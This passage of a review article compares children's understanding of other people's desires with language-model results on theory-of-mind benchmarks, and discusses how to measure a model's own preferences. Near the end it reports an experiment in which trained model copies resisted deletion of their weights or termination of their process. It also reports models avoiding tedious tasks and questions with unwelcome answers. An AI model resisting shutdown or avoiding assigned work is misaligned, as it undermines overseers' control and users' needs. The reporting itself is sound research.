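Schünemann and colleagues tested 61 children aged two and a half to nearly five. In the younger half, 21 of 31 children passed the stories about bad desires, but only six passed the false-belief task. Sixteen passed only the bad-desire stories, and one passed only the false-belief task. The younger children also did worse with neutral desires than with bad ones, perhaps because a threat to tear up a painting is easier to remember. The symmetry view predicts the opposite. About three-quarters of the older children passed each of the bad-desire and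 false-belief tasks.

The children could have passed by remembering Tom's words. To check this, the researchers had children recall a character's belief, and scores on this version closely followed scores on the ordinary false-belief task. There would be no obvious reason for this if the recall version measured only memory for what someone had said.

The asymmetry view has better evidence, at least when the experimenter asks directly what someone wants. Results that support the symmetry view mostly come from tasks in which children must infer an emotion, follow a complicated game or act against a playmate. Each of these demands could make a child fail for other reasons. The asymmetry may arise because a child has to suppress the truth to attribute a false belief, but not to attribute a desire. Disagreements about what to do are also a much bigger part of a three-year-old's life than disagreements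 about facts.

The dispute matters less for detecting projection than it might seem, because both sides agree that three-year-olds can avoid assuming that someone else shares their tastes. A child who thinks that carrots are good for Mr. Jones may not understand his point of view, but has still not assumed that he shares the child's taste for cookies.

### When the child is one of the players

In most of these stories the child has no stake in the outcome. The sticker game is useful because the child can either watch two dolls disagree or disagree with a puppet, under the same rules. Rakoczy and colleagues found almost no difference between the two versions in 2007. But Rakoczy (2010), in *Executive function and the development of belief–desire psychology*, tested 54 somewhat older children and found that they were significantly better at saying what the players wanted when they were not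 playing themselves.

Children who were better at the game also tended to be better at ignoring a command from a "mean" puppet while obeying a "nice" one. This link remained after Rakoczy controlled for age, vocabulary and working memory. The result suggests that children need some self-control to handle conflicting desires, which counts against the idea that only false beliefs require it.

The children's errors did not always favour their own desires. In Rakoczy's first experiment, with 80 children, only 13 of 76 gave both correct emotions after the puppet's sticker had won, compared with 57 of 76 after their own had won. Most of those who got it wrong said that both players were happy, and a few explained that they were happy because the puppet was. The other four children could not do the task because they kept changing their choice of sticker to match the puppet's. They may have been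 polite, or may really have changed their minds, but either way the task no longer contained a disagreement. A tester using a similar game with a language model has to check that the model's own preference does not change after it hears the other player's.

The 2018 study also included a competitive game in which the colour of a card determined whether the child, a puppet called Froggy, both or neither could stamp their paper. Children correctly judged what Froggy wanted when only one player could stamp. When both could stamp, nothing in the game settled whether Froggy would be pleased. Thirty children said that neither they nor Froggy wanted that result and ten said that both did, so these children gave Froggy the same attitude as their own. They may have been projecting, or they may have reasonably assumed that two people playing the same game are equally competitive.

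### Past and future desires

A person's own desires also change, so a child may have to set aside a present desire to report a past one or predict a future one. *What will you want tomorrow?* (Martin-Ordas and Atance, 2021) reviews several tasks of this kind. In one, children eat a snack until they are full and then say whether they were hungry before. Four-year-olds get this right, but three-year-olds do not. In another, children say whether they will prefer a sweet drink or coffee as adults, and only five-year-olds do better than chance.

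In the hardest version, children eat salty pretzels until they are thirsty, then choose between pretzels and water for tomorrow. They overwhelmingly choose water, although children who are not thirsty choose pretzels. Even seven-year-olds struggle with this, as do older children and adults. The usual explanation is that their current thirst distorts their prediction of what they will want later.

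Martin-Ordas and Atance tested this explanation by making the experimenter thirsty instead of the child. The experimenter told 144 children aged three to five that she liked crisps more than water. Some of them also heard that she had just eaten a bag of crisps and was very thirsty. Only 36% to 38% of this second group at each age predicted that she would want crisps tomorrow, compared with 54% to 76% of the children who had not heard that she was thirsty. Of 12 adults who heard that she was thirsty, 11 correctly chose crisps for tomorrow.

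The children's own thirst made no significant difference to their predictions for the thirsty experimenter. They seem not to have understood that her thirst would pass. An error that looks egocentric when children predict their own desires may therefore be partly a misunderstanding of how thirst works. When the experimenter had said nothing about being hungry or thirsty, children who said they were hungry chose crisps for her more often, which hints at a more egocentric error. But this was only one of several comparisons, so it could easily be a chance result.

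### What each task can tell a tester

The tasks differ in what a child has to understand and in whether the child's own desire would lead to the wrong answer, which is necessary for a task to reveal projection.

| Task | What it adds to the easier tasks | Does the child's own desire favour a wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict where Sam will look for his rabbit | Connecting a desire to an action | No, and the child may want the same thing as Sam |
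| Predict Mr. Jones's snack | Attributing a preference that differs from the child's | Yes, for every child |
| Say where Susi and Tom want their boat to go | Keeping track of two desires for one outcome | No |
| Play the sticker game against a puppet | The same, with the child as one of the players | Yes |
| Say what Tom wanted done to the painting | Attributing a desire for something bad | Only if the child wants the painting to survive |
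| Choose tomorrow's snack while thirsty | Allowing for a desire that will change | Yes, the child's present desire |
| Choose tomorrow's snack for a thirsty adult | The same, for someone else | Usually not |

The most informative comparison is between two versions of one game, such as the sticker game with and without the child as a player. A child who fails both versions may not understand the rules or may not be able to track two desires. A child who fails only when playing is more likely to have trouble setting aside their own desire. A tester could similarly compare a language model's answers about two users who disagree with its answers about a user who disagrees with the model.

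The form of the question also matters. Three-year-olds did best when the experimenter asked what someone wanted, and worse when they had to name an emotion or make a competitive move. Many of the children in Proft and colleagues' competitive game could say what Sticky wanted, which their choice of tray alone would not have shown.

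## What happened when the tasks were given to language models

Researchers have turned both the food-request task and the diverse-desires task into written questions for language models, with results that seem to contradict each other. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 models a version of the food-request task, and they averaged about 60%, with one scoring 5%. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a version of the diverse-desires task, and all of them scored between 93% and 100%. Newer models account for part of the gap, but differences between the questions probably account for more of it.

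### An early attempt

*ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models from 2023 on 2,860 multiple-choice questions about other people's minds. Twenty of the questions were about "discrepant desires", where two people want different things. In one story, Li Hua loves outdoor adventures, while Wang Fang, a librarian, likes quiet weekends with books. Li Hua invites Wang Fang out for the weekend, and the model has to choose whether he plans to take her hiking, to the library, to a sports park or skiing.

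The two strongest models were versions of GPT-4 from June and November 2023. They scored 40% and 45% in English, and 70% and 50% in Chinese. Both scored between 90% and 100% on 20 questions about "multiple desires", where one person has more than one desire.

This is weak evidence that GPT-4 had trouble with conflicting tastes. The questions may partly explain the low score, since the graduate students who answered the Chinese questions also got only 70% on discrepant desires, against 100% on multiple desires. Hiking and skiing would both suit Li Hua, the library would suit Wang Fang, and nothing in the story indicates whose taste he will follow. There were also only 20 questions, so the difference between 50% and 70% is four answers. Even a clear failure would not have been projection, because neither taste was the model's own.

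### The food-request task in *CogToM*

*CogToM* (January 2026) contains 8,513 questions in Chinese and English, covering 46 tasks. Its food-request questions are much closer to the 1997 experiment. In the published example, "you" are sitting in a room with a woman called Ayaka. She tastes a carrot with a look of disgust, broccoli with a happy expression and a cookie with a pained one, and says what she thinks of each. Later she holds out her hand and asks for a little more. The model is then told that "you" love cookies but dislike broccoli and carrots, and has to choose whether "you" would hand her broccoli, cookies, carrot or orange.

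Broccoli is the correct answer, and cookies are the egocentric option. The task repeats the mismatched condition of the original experiment with two more foods, but it has no matched condition. The story also assigns the model a love of cookies, which may not be the same as a preference the model already has.

Tong and colleagues told the models to answer with only a letter and no reasoning. They asked every question five times with the options in different orders and averaged the results. They had used GPT-5.1 to write most of the questions from examples, and graduate students then answered them independently as a check. The students agreed on all the food-request questions, so these do not seem ambiguous in the way that Li Hua's weekend is.

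The 22 models averaged about 95% on questions about multiple desires and about 60% on the food-request questions. Mixtral 8x7B dropped from nearly 100% to about 65%, Llama 2 7B scored below 20%, and Qwen-7B-Chat scored 5%. All three models date from 2023.

The comparison with multiple desires is less informative than it looks. In the published example, a boy called Tom finds some money and is thinking about how to spend it when he stops to help his aunt pick apples. The model has to say what he will do afterwards, and the correct answer is that he will go to the store. Nobody else in the story wants something different from what Tom wants, so a model could do well on such questions without being able to handle a conflict between two people's preferences.

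*CogToM* contains a better comparison, a set of stories in which twins disagree. In one, Luna wants hotpot for their birthday and Lluvia wants steamed fish, and the model has to say where each would take the family. The twins' preferences conflict, but neither belongs to "you". A model that passed the twins' stories but failed Ayaka's would resemble a child who can follow the sticker game when watching it but not when playing it.

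### What a score of 5% means

A model that guessed at random would get about 28 of the 112 food-request questions right. Qwen-7B-Chat got the equivalent of about six, so something must have drawn it towards the wrong foods. Always choosing the same letter would not explain the low score, because the order of the options changed and such a model would score 25%. The model could also follow the answer format, since it scored 71% on another *CogToM* task with the same instructions.

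Projection is one candidate, but several other ways of choosing would also lead to a wrong answer.

| How the model chooses | What it hands Ayaka |
|---|---|
| The food Ayaka enjoyed | Broccoli (correct) |
| The food "you" love | Cookies |
| The food most people would prefer | Probably cookies |
| The food Ayaka tasted last | Cookies |
| A food "you" dislike | Broccoli or carrot |
| A food nobody has said they dislike | Orange |

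Tong and colleagues report how often each model was right, but not which wrong food it chose. If Qwen-7B-Chat mostly chose cookies, it may have been projecting. If it mostly chose the orange, it was more likely choosing a compromise between two people's dislikes, which would be a mistake but not an egocentric one.

Even a consistent choice of cookies would not show that a model thinks Ayaka likes them. The question is about what "you" would do, not what Ayaka likes, so a model could answer it by predicting that a cookie lover would share cookies, without attributing any preference to Ayaka. The 14-month-olds who handed over crackers may also have attributed no preference to the recipient. Asking which food Ayaka prefers would help to distinguish between these explanations.

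The results are also a poor guide to current models. Nine of the 22 models have 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or fewer, which is small by today's standards. If those nine had averaged 10% and the other 13 had averaged 95%, the overall average would still have been about 60%. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max from late 2025, scored above 80% across all 46 tasks together. When Tong and colleagues discuss the weaknesses of the strongest models, their example is a task about what people know, not the food-request task.

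GPT-5.1 supplied an answer with each question it wrote, and its answers to the food-request questions all matched the students'. This suggests that the model can do the task easily, but it was not a test, because anyone who writes a question already knows the intended answer.

### The diverse-desires task in *CoMMET*

*CoMMET*, which first appeared in March 2026, contains 591 illustrated stories modelled on a test for children. The model answers questions as each story unfolds, and each answer can affect what it reads next. One story introduces Sam at snack time and shows an apple and a chocolate bar. The model first answers which snack it likes best. It then reads "But look, Sam likes the other snack better" and predicts which one Sam will pick.

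The model may name either snack first, and the correct second answer is then the other one. As in Mr. Jones's story, Sam's preference therefore always differs from the one the test-taker has just stated. This is an advantage over *CogToM*, where what "you" like is part of the story. However, a single statement is weak evidence of what a model prefers, and the model may have named a snack only because it was asked to.

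GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick got every desire story right, both with and without pictures. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 93% without pictures and 100% with them, while Llama 3.2 11B scored 98% without and 93% with. These percentages are consistent with a set of 42 stories, in which case 93% would mean three wrong answers.

Those failures may not have been mistakes about Sam. A story counts as correct only if every answer in it is correct, and only the two snacks are accepted as answers to the opening question. A model that said it does not eat could fail the story before being told anything about Sam.

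The larger problem is that a model can pass just by naming the other item, as it can with Mr. Jones. If the model has said "apple", "the other snack" can only mean the chocolate. It could answer just as well if the story said an arrow pointed to the other snack and asked which snack the arrow pointed to.

Unlike the original diverse-desires task, *CoMMET* includes some stories in which the second child likes the same item as the first. A model that always named the other item would fail these stories, but a model could still pass both kinds by repeating whichever preference it had just read. The near-perfect scores do show that these models rarely answered with their own stated choice when a story plainly said that someone liked something else, since a model that always gave people its own favourite would have failed every story like Sam's.

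### Why the scores differ so much

The three sets of questions differ in several ways at once.

| | *ToMBench*, discrepant desires | *CogToM*, food request | *CoMMET*, desire stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences conflict? | Two characters' | "Yours", as the story assigns it, and Ayaka's | In Sam's story, the model's stated choice and Sam's |
| How does the model learn the other person's preference? | From a description of their habits | From facial expressions and remarks | From a direct statement |
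| How does it answer? | One of four options | One of four options, with no reasoning | In its own words |
| Which models? | Ten from 2023 | 22 from 2023 to 2025 | Seven from 2024 to 2026 |
| Result | 40% and 45% for two versions of GPT-4 in English | About 60% on average | 93% to 100% |

The age of the models must explain part of the difference between *CogToM* and *CoMMET*, because *CogToM*'s weakest results come from models that *CoMMET* does not include. But age is unlikely to explain all of it. Llama 3.2 11B, a small model from 2024, got only 45% of *CoMMET*'s text-only stories right overall but 98% of the ones about desires, so the desire stories must be very easy.

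The questions about Sam are easy partly because the model reads what Sam likes immediately before answering. Ayaka's reactions are also fairly explicit, since she calls the broccoli delicious, but the model has to match three reactions to three foods, and a sentence about "your" tastes comes between those reactions and the question. Neither story requires the model to infer a preference from what someone does.

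*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021), a test for AI systems in general, checks whether a system ties a preference to the character who showed it. The system watches a character in a simple animated world repeatedly go to the same one of two objects, even though the objects keep moving. It should then expect that character to choose the same object next time, but have little or no expectation about a new character. The new character serves as a control, because a system that had only learned which object is popular would expect everyone to go to it. A default preference produces the same error.

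The ban on reasoning may also have lowered *CogToM*'s scores, though the evidence is mixed. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step almost never improved their overall results. On the English questions about discrepant desires, it raised the score of GPT-4's June version from 40% to 65% but left the November version's at 45%. Those models are from 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, so newer ones may benefit more.

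None of this explains why a model would score below 25%. An old model that could not follow the story, or that needed more time to think, should score near chance. For it to score 5%, something must steer it toward a wrong answer. This is most likely the competing preference, which in *CogToM* comes right before the choice and states that "you" dislike the correct food. In *CoMMET*, the model's own choice comes earlier, and the last thing it reads before the question points to the correct answer.

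A tester could check this by deleting the sentence about "your" tastes. If Qwen-7B-Chat then chose broccoli, the sentence had caused the errors. If it still chose cookies, the errors probably came from a general assumption that anyone would want cookies. The tester could also give the love of cookies to a third character to see whether it matters that the competing taste is "yours".

### Egocentric errors in tests with pictures

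Pictures made little difference to how models did on *CoMMET*'s desire stories, because the text already contained the answers. Models do much worse when they have to use a picture to work out what someone else can see. In one story from the original children's test, a girl called Marie asks her father for "the big cookie". There are a small, a medium and a large cookie in the kitchen, but he can see only the small and medium ones from where he is standing. The model has to say which cookie he will pack for her.

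The correct answer is the medium cookie, since it is the biggest one Marie's father can see. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both chose the large one. When Chen, Jiang and colleagues told the models that he packs the medium cookie and asked why, the models gave explanations such as that the large one might be too big for a snack. Both got Marie's preference right but answered as if her father could also see the large cookie.

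Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See*, had already found a similar split in more than 300 tests. Models that accept both pictures and text were good at recognising people's intentions but poor at working out how a scene looks from another position.

Frontier models still make egocentric errors. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, tested nine of them on the Director Task in August. In this task, someone gives instructions about a set of objects but cannot see all of them. The egocentric error is to choose an object hidden from the speaker, such as the smallest ball on the shelves when the speaker asks for the smallest ball but can see only two larger ones. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models made this error on 78% of trials. Reasoning greatly helped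 several of them, which is another reason to be careful with results from tests that forbid it.

Current models can therefore be strongly egocentric about what people see and still answer almost all simple questions about what people like correctly. The visual errors should not be taken as evidence that models project their preferences, because working out what someone can see from the other side of a set of shelves requires spatial reasoning, while in most of the desire stories somebody has said what they like. But the visual tests are better designed in one respect, since the model is shown the object that could lead it to the egocentric answer. The desire tests have no equally clear way to establish that the competing preference is the model's own.

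### Do models reverse the children's order?

Tong and colleagues also arranged six of their tasks in the order in which children usually master them, from the food-request task to hidden emotions. Qwen-7B-Chat generally did better on the tasks children master later, scoring 5%, 28%, 52%, 40%, 68% and 71%. They call this pattern a "developmental inversion" and report it for a considerable portion of the models. They conclude that models probably simulate theory of mind by matching patterns in language, instead of developing it as people do.

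GPT-5.1 fits this pattern less well. It scored 96% on hidden emotions but only 62% on the *see-know task*, which tests whether a model treats what people know as dependent on what they have seen. The low score is surprising for an otherwise strong model, but the task comes in the middle of the sequence and does not involve preferences.

A more basic problem is that a task's difficulty depends on how the tester writes it. In one hidden-emotion question, a teacher reads out the mistakes in a boy's essay, the class laughs, and he forces a smile and makes fun of his own writing. The model has to pick his real feeling from happy, nervous, sad and excited. It could answer correctly using only information about how people usually feel when a class laughs at them. The story does not mention how "you" feel, so there is no competing emotion to mislead the model. The food-request question does contain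 a misleading sentence, placed where it is most likely to affect the answer. Removing that sentence, or adding a similar one to the essay story, might change the order of difficulty.

*CoMMET*'s results suggest the opposite. The table shows the percentage of stories each model got entirely right when given no pictures. The last column is for stories that combine desires with mistaken beliefs. In one, a boy changes his mind about which toy he wants, but his mother does not hear him.

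| Tested in 2026 | Desire | Belief | Belief and desire combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 98% | 55% | 14% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 74% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 92% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 93% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 96% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 98% | 57% |
| Adult volunteers | 100% | 84% | 25% |

Every model did better on desires than on beliefs, as children do. This is not strong evidence that models follow the children's order, because the longer stories give a model more chances to make a mistake. The story about the toy has five questions, and one wrong answer fails it. The volunteers also did worst on these stories, and there were only eight of them in all. But the results show that the reversal does not hold for language models in general. It describes how some models, mostly older ones judging by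 the published examples, responded to one set of questions.

Both sets of results also measure something different from what psychologists mean by an order of development. Wellman and Liu's scale depends on which tasks each child passed, which average scores do not show. To test for a scale, Tong and colleagues would have to set a pass mark for each task and count how many of the 22 models passed a later task after failing an earlier one. Without that count, it is unclear whether Qwen-7B-Chat is one of many such models or one of a few.

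*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for children to understand desires before beliefs. It describes children's reasoning about other people as if it were a small programming language. The language needs a recursive structure to represent a belief, which a child develops later, but only a simpler statement that someone wants something to represent a desire. A child could therefore work out that Ayaka wants broccoli before working out where Maxi will look for his chocolate. A language model has no obvious need to start with the simpler language, because its training text includes sentences about both beliefs and desires from the beginning. If models do learn about desires first, the reason may be different.

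### Following a model through training

Testing a model repeatedly during training is the direct way to find out what it learns first. In June 2026, Rivière, Jones and Trott did this for false beliefs in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. They used two model families, Olmo 2 and Pythia, whose developers have published copies saved at many points in training.

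Their 192 short passages are versions of the false-belief task. In one, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out. While he is away, Marta moves it to the fridge. David comes back, and the passage ends with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The researchers measured whether the model assigned a higher probability to "garage" or "fridge" as the next word. They also tested whether the model could keep track of the facts, with endings such as "At the end of the story, the wine was in the".

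The largest model, Olmo 2 13B, generally learned to report where the object was before it learned to predict where someone with a false belief would look, and it remained better at reporting the location. Rivière and colleagues call this order a "developmentally appropriate sequence". It makes sense, since a model has to keep track of the object to work out what someone believes about it.

Success on false beliefs also required both a large model and a lot of training text. The Pythia models, which were trained on about a tenth as much text as Olmo 2, stayed at chance whatever their size. Of the Olmo 2 models, only the 7B and 13B did better than chance by the end of the main stage of pretraining, and only when the passage ended with "thinks". Without that word they did worse than chance. Training the 13B model further, to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, improved its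 results on the endings without "thinks".

The 13B model's answers seem to have depended partly on the word "thinks" when they should have depended on an understanding of David's mind. The word made the model more likely to choose the original location even when David had watched Marta move the wine. The model made the same mistake about Marta, who had moved the wine herself and so knew where it was. It was also bad at identifying who had put the object in its original place, although it could often predict where that person would look for it.

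Rivière and colleagues did not test desires, so their results neither support nor contradict the claim that models learn about false beliefs before differing tastes. A tester could use the saved copies to check this claim by writing passages in which Ayaka enjoys broccoli and dislikes cookies, ending them with "Ayaka reaches for the", and seeing when the model begins to favour "broccoli". Matched passages in which she enjoys the cookies would show whether the model's prediction depended on her taste. The tester would also need to vary the wording, because a model that reacts to "thinks" regardless of what a character knows might react the same way to "likes" or "the other".

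## Establishing what the model itself prefers

A model can't project its own preference onto someone else unless it has a stable one. Suppose a model picks an apple half the time and chocolate the other half. A tester asks once, gets "apple", and introduces a boy who likes chocolate. The tester records a mismatched trial, but the model might as easily have picked chocolate, so it had no preference that could bias it towards the wrong answer. If it gets the boy's choice right, that shows only that it can follow the story.

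Repacholi and Gopnik let the toddlers taste both foods to learn which one each child preferred, which identified the few with unusual tastes. A language model can't taste anything, so the tester has to assign it a preference, ask for one, infer one from repeated choices, or train one in.

### Assigning a preference or asking for one

A tester can assign a model a preference in one sentence, as *CogToM* did by telling models that "you" love cookies. The tester then knows what the preference is and can reverse it. Besides giving the model a statement to repeat, the sentence can change its choices. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between pairs of tasks, then trained a probe to predict from a model's activations how strongly it favoured each task. Adding a sentence such as "you adore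 cheese" changed which tasks the models chose. For tasks on that subject, the changes in the probe's readings and in the models' choices had a correlation of about 0.95. The internal signal that tracked the models' ordinary preferences therefore tracked the assigned ones too.

The weakness of this method is that it states the model's preference and the other person's in the same prompt, so a model that hands Ayaka a cookie may have used the wrong sentence. A carelessly worded prompt can even instruct the model to make this mistake. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) gave three Claude models a trivial preference about cats and told them to reflect it whenever cats came up. This suited a study of whether an irrelevant preference would alter the models' assessments of themselves, but in a test of projection, the same instruction would tell the model to project. Assigned preferences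 also reveal nothing about the preferences that assistants already have.

A tester can use one more question to ask the model what it prefers. The answer is a *stated preference*, or what the model says it favours. *CoMMET* relies on a single stated preference, even when the model is indifferent.

Models may often be indifferent. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Each model gave one of these neutral answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons. Snacks may be easier to choose between than moral values, but forcing a model to choose between snacks could still hide indifference.

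Mahajan and colleagues also compared the models' stated preferences with their *revealed preferences*, the preferences implied by their choices, here in 3,000 moral dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.2 when the model had to pick a value every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could give a neutral answer about the values and the researchers excluded the neutral answers. A stated preference is therefore a better guide to behaviour if the model could have declined to state one. When models could also be neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation often fell to zero or below, because so few decisive choices remained.

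### Inferring a preference from repeated choices

One way to test what a model prefers is to have it do the task it chooses. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues tested 20 models this way in *AI Revealed Preferences* (August 2026). Each model was given two tasks, wrote its choice on the first line of its answer, and then immediately did that task.

In the first experiment, models chose between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other. A model might choose between converting 40 temperatures and 80, or between writing 40 crossword clues and 80. Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, even for answers of the same length. The difference was larger in more capable models.

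The second experiment used 180 real questions from Quora and 20 invented ones. The researchers let models write about anything they liked, then invented questions that would prompt similar writing, such as one about why fungi are so special. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to every category of real ones. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically large enough for it to choose the favourite 97% of the time.

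The third experiment used 180 tasks from different kinds of jobs. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest, although the models agreed with each other less than they had about the questions.

The leisure and tedium results are useful because a default preference is unlikely to explain them. Few users want an assistant that would rather reflect on fungi than fix their computer, or that avoids tedious work. The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, but this is harder to interpret because it could be their own preference or a guess about what the person asking would like.

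Wang and colleagues argue that having to do the task gives the model a stake in its choice, as real money does in an economics experiment. That is debatable, since nobody has shown that converting 80 temperatures is worse for a model than converting 40. But a model can have a preference in the thin sense even if the longer task is no worse for it. A more practical problem is that the tasks differ in many ways, so a model that avoids real estate tasks may be avoiding some other feature those tasks share.

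*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026) used simpler items. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 35B chose between two numbers, two first names or the names of two imaginary cities. For each kind of item, each model saw about 200 pairs, in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question, for a total of about 20,000 comparisons.

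The models chose the larger number 70% to 79% of the time, depending on the model. They chose the name that was more popular for babies born in 2020 65% to 75% of the time. The effect in the paper's title was weaker. The models chose names with more soft, "bouba"-like sounds 53% to 62% of the time, and the difference was statistically significant for only three of the five models. These are averages over many pairs, so a tester who needs to know whether a model reliably prefers one particular name to another has to measure that pair.

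### How order and wording affect the answer

A model can appear to have a preference just because it tends to pick the first option. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, checked for this by offering 12 models two identical investments. On a scale where 1 means treating the two alike, nine scored below 0.1, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which scored zero.

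The same 12 models all got a perfect score for favouring an investment that was clearly better on return and risk, and they rarely showed circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Position affected their choices most when the options were otherwise similar. A tester should therefore look for pairs where the model has a strong preference.

Buchanan and Foster also found that adding a third, clearly worse investment changed how strongly models favoured one of the original two. If a tester measures a preference using two snacks, its strength may differ in a question with four, like Ayaka's.

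Wang and colleagues found that the effect of an option's position varied widely between models. When two job tasks were otherwise equally attractive, Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, was 257 times as likely to choose the first as the second. They estimated that GPT-5.4 would choose the second about 61% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro would choose the first about 52% of the time. Models that reasoned before answering tended to be less affected.

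The wording of the question also matters, and it can mislead a tester who looks only for consistency. Blumer and colleagues found the ranking that best fitted a set of choices, then counted the choices that contradicted it. When they took the majority choice across the 50 wordings for each pair, 7% of the results for names and 17% of those for numbers contradicted the best ranking. For individual wordings of the question about numbers, the figure ranged from 0.2% to a third.

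The model answered most consistently when asked which number it would "put first", and "personally fancy" was one of the wordings it answered least consistently. It could easily answer the first question consistently by putting the numbers in order, without preferring either. Consistent answers are necessary for a stable preference, but they are not enough to establish one.

Some inconsistency remains even when the order and wording stay the same. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models repeatedly compare 50 jokes and, separately, 50 people whom a runaway car might hit. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Random errors around a single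 ranking could not explain the overall pattern of such cycles. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may have several internally consistent rankings and use different ones on different occasions.

If that is right, a model that picks chocolate 70% of the time might strongly prefer chocolate in seven conversations out of ten and apples in the other three. A tester who measured its preference in one conversation and tested the model in another would often be wrong about which food it preferred in the second. The evidence for this is mixed, though. Some models also seemed to need several rankings when comparing the populations of American cities, where there is a right answer. Gaps in their knowledge may explain that, and a similarly ordinary cause may explain part of the disagreement about jokes.

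### Training a preference in

A tester can also train two copies of a model to have opposite favourites, then give both the same test. Because the prompts are identical, a reliable difference in the copies' answers about other people must come from the training.

Buchanan and Foster showed that training can set a preference quite precisely. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have particular attitudes to risk, on a scale where higher numbers mean more caution. The original model scored 0.009. On investments not seen in training, the copy with a target of 0.0001 scored 0.000087, and the copy with a target of 0.0045 scored 0.00456. Training can also give a model a simple favourite. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), investigators had to find models' hidden preferences for owls or for Fanta. One set of instructions recommended asking the same question several times and looking for suspiciously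 consistent answers.

But training can change more than the tester intends. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3 32B on more than 12,000 synthetic documents each. Some copies were trained on documents describing people as mostly using AI to help others, and some on documents describing people as mostly using it to exploit others. The second group became less trusting of people in general and scored higher on traits such as manipulativeness. Their behaviour also did not match their answers. They reported less trust on a questionnaire than the other trained copies, but sent more money to strangers in a game than the original model did.

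Documents about a model that loves owls might similarly teach it that owls are popular. Its default preference would then change along with its own, and the tester could no longer separate the two, so the tester has to measure both after training. Training is also the most expensive of the four methods, especially since a careful tester will train several copies for each preference, as Kumar and colleagues did. It requires a model that the tester can modify, and the result applies to the modified copy, which nobody uses as an assistant.

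### Which self has the preference?

A single line in the prompt can reverse what a model favours. In the main task of *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, a model read a list of good and bad words and wrote the name of one of two AI models after each. The table shows how often GPT-4o favoured GPT, either by pairing GPT with a good word or its competitor with a bad one.

| How the researchers reached GPT-4o | GPT or Gemini? | GPT or Claude? |
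|---|---|---|
| Through the public website | 98% | 90% |
| Through the developers' interface, with no identity given | 53% | 51% |
| The same, told that it was ChatGPT | 94% | 91% |
| The same, told that it was the competitor | 0.2% | 0.4% |

GPT-4o did not reliably identify itself unless told which model it was. When it was given an identity, true or false, it favoured the matching name. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, though telling it that it was ChatGPT removed its preference for Gemini over GPT without reversing it. The effect also occurred with an invented model called Kingo. Telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" did not make it favour GPT, so mentioning a name was not enough to produce the effect.

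When the researchers replaced the names with words such as "me" and "them", both models favoured "me" without being given an identity. The stable preference seems to be for whatever the model takes to be itself, which the prompt determines. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be harder to mislead about their identity.

A model's preferences also depend on the character it is playing. Gilg and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B play several characters, including an evil one whose preferences tended to be slightly opposed to those of the usual assistant. The characters shared some of the internal machinery for representing preferences, but the researchers found no clear sign of a common underlying set of preferences. It may therefore make no sense to ask what a model prefers apart from any character.

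In an October study, *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) went further and changed what "I" refers to. They trained copies of five models on 1,200 short dialogues each. Depending on the copy, the dialogues described the model as its weights (its parameters), the process now running, its whole family of models, its goal, or its preferences. They removed anything from the dialogues that expressed a wish or a value judgement.

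The copies nevertheless became more protective of whatever they had learned to identify with. For example, copies that identified with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models. Copies that identified with the running process rejected ending it 52 points more often. The copies did not become more resistant to change in general. The situations were hypothetical, and Hao and Ho trained each copy only once, but the pattern was similar across all five models.

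Hao and Ho also asked whether an identical copy running elsewhere would be the same self. The original models answered yes less than 1% of the time, whereas copies that identified with their weights did so 70% of the time. If the original models' answers are right, a tester who measures a preference in one conversation might be dealing with a different self in the next.

A tester does not have to accept the model's view of what it is, but does have to decide whether to test the preferences of the weights, a single conversation or the assistant character. Testing the weights would mean looking for preferences that stay the same whatever character the model plays, and there may not be any. Testing a single conversation would mean asking for the model's preference and testing it in the same conversation, where the first answer could influence the second. The assistant character is the best choice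 for diagnosing assistants, because users interact with it. The tester can set up the character with the same prompt in many separate conversations.

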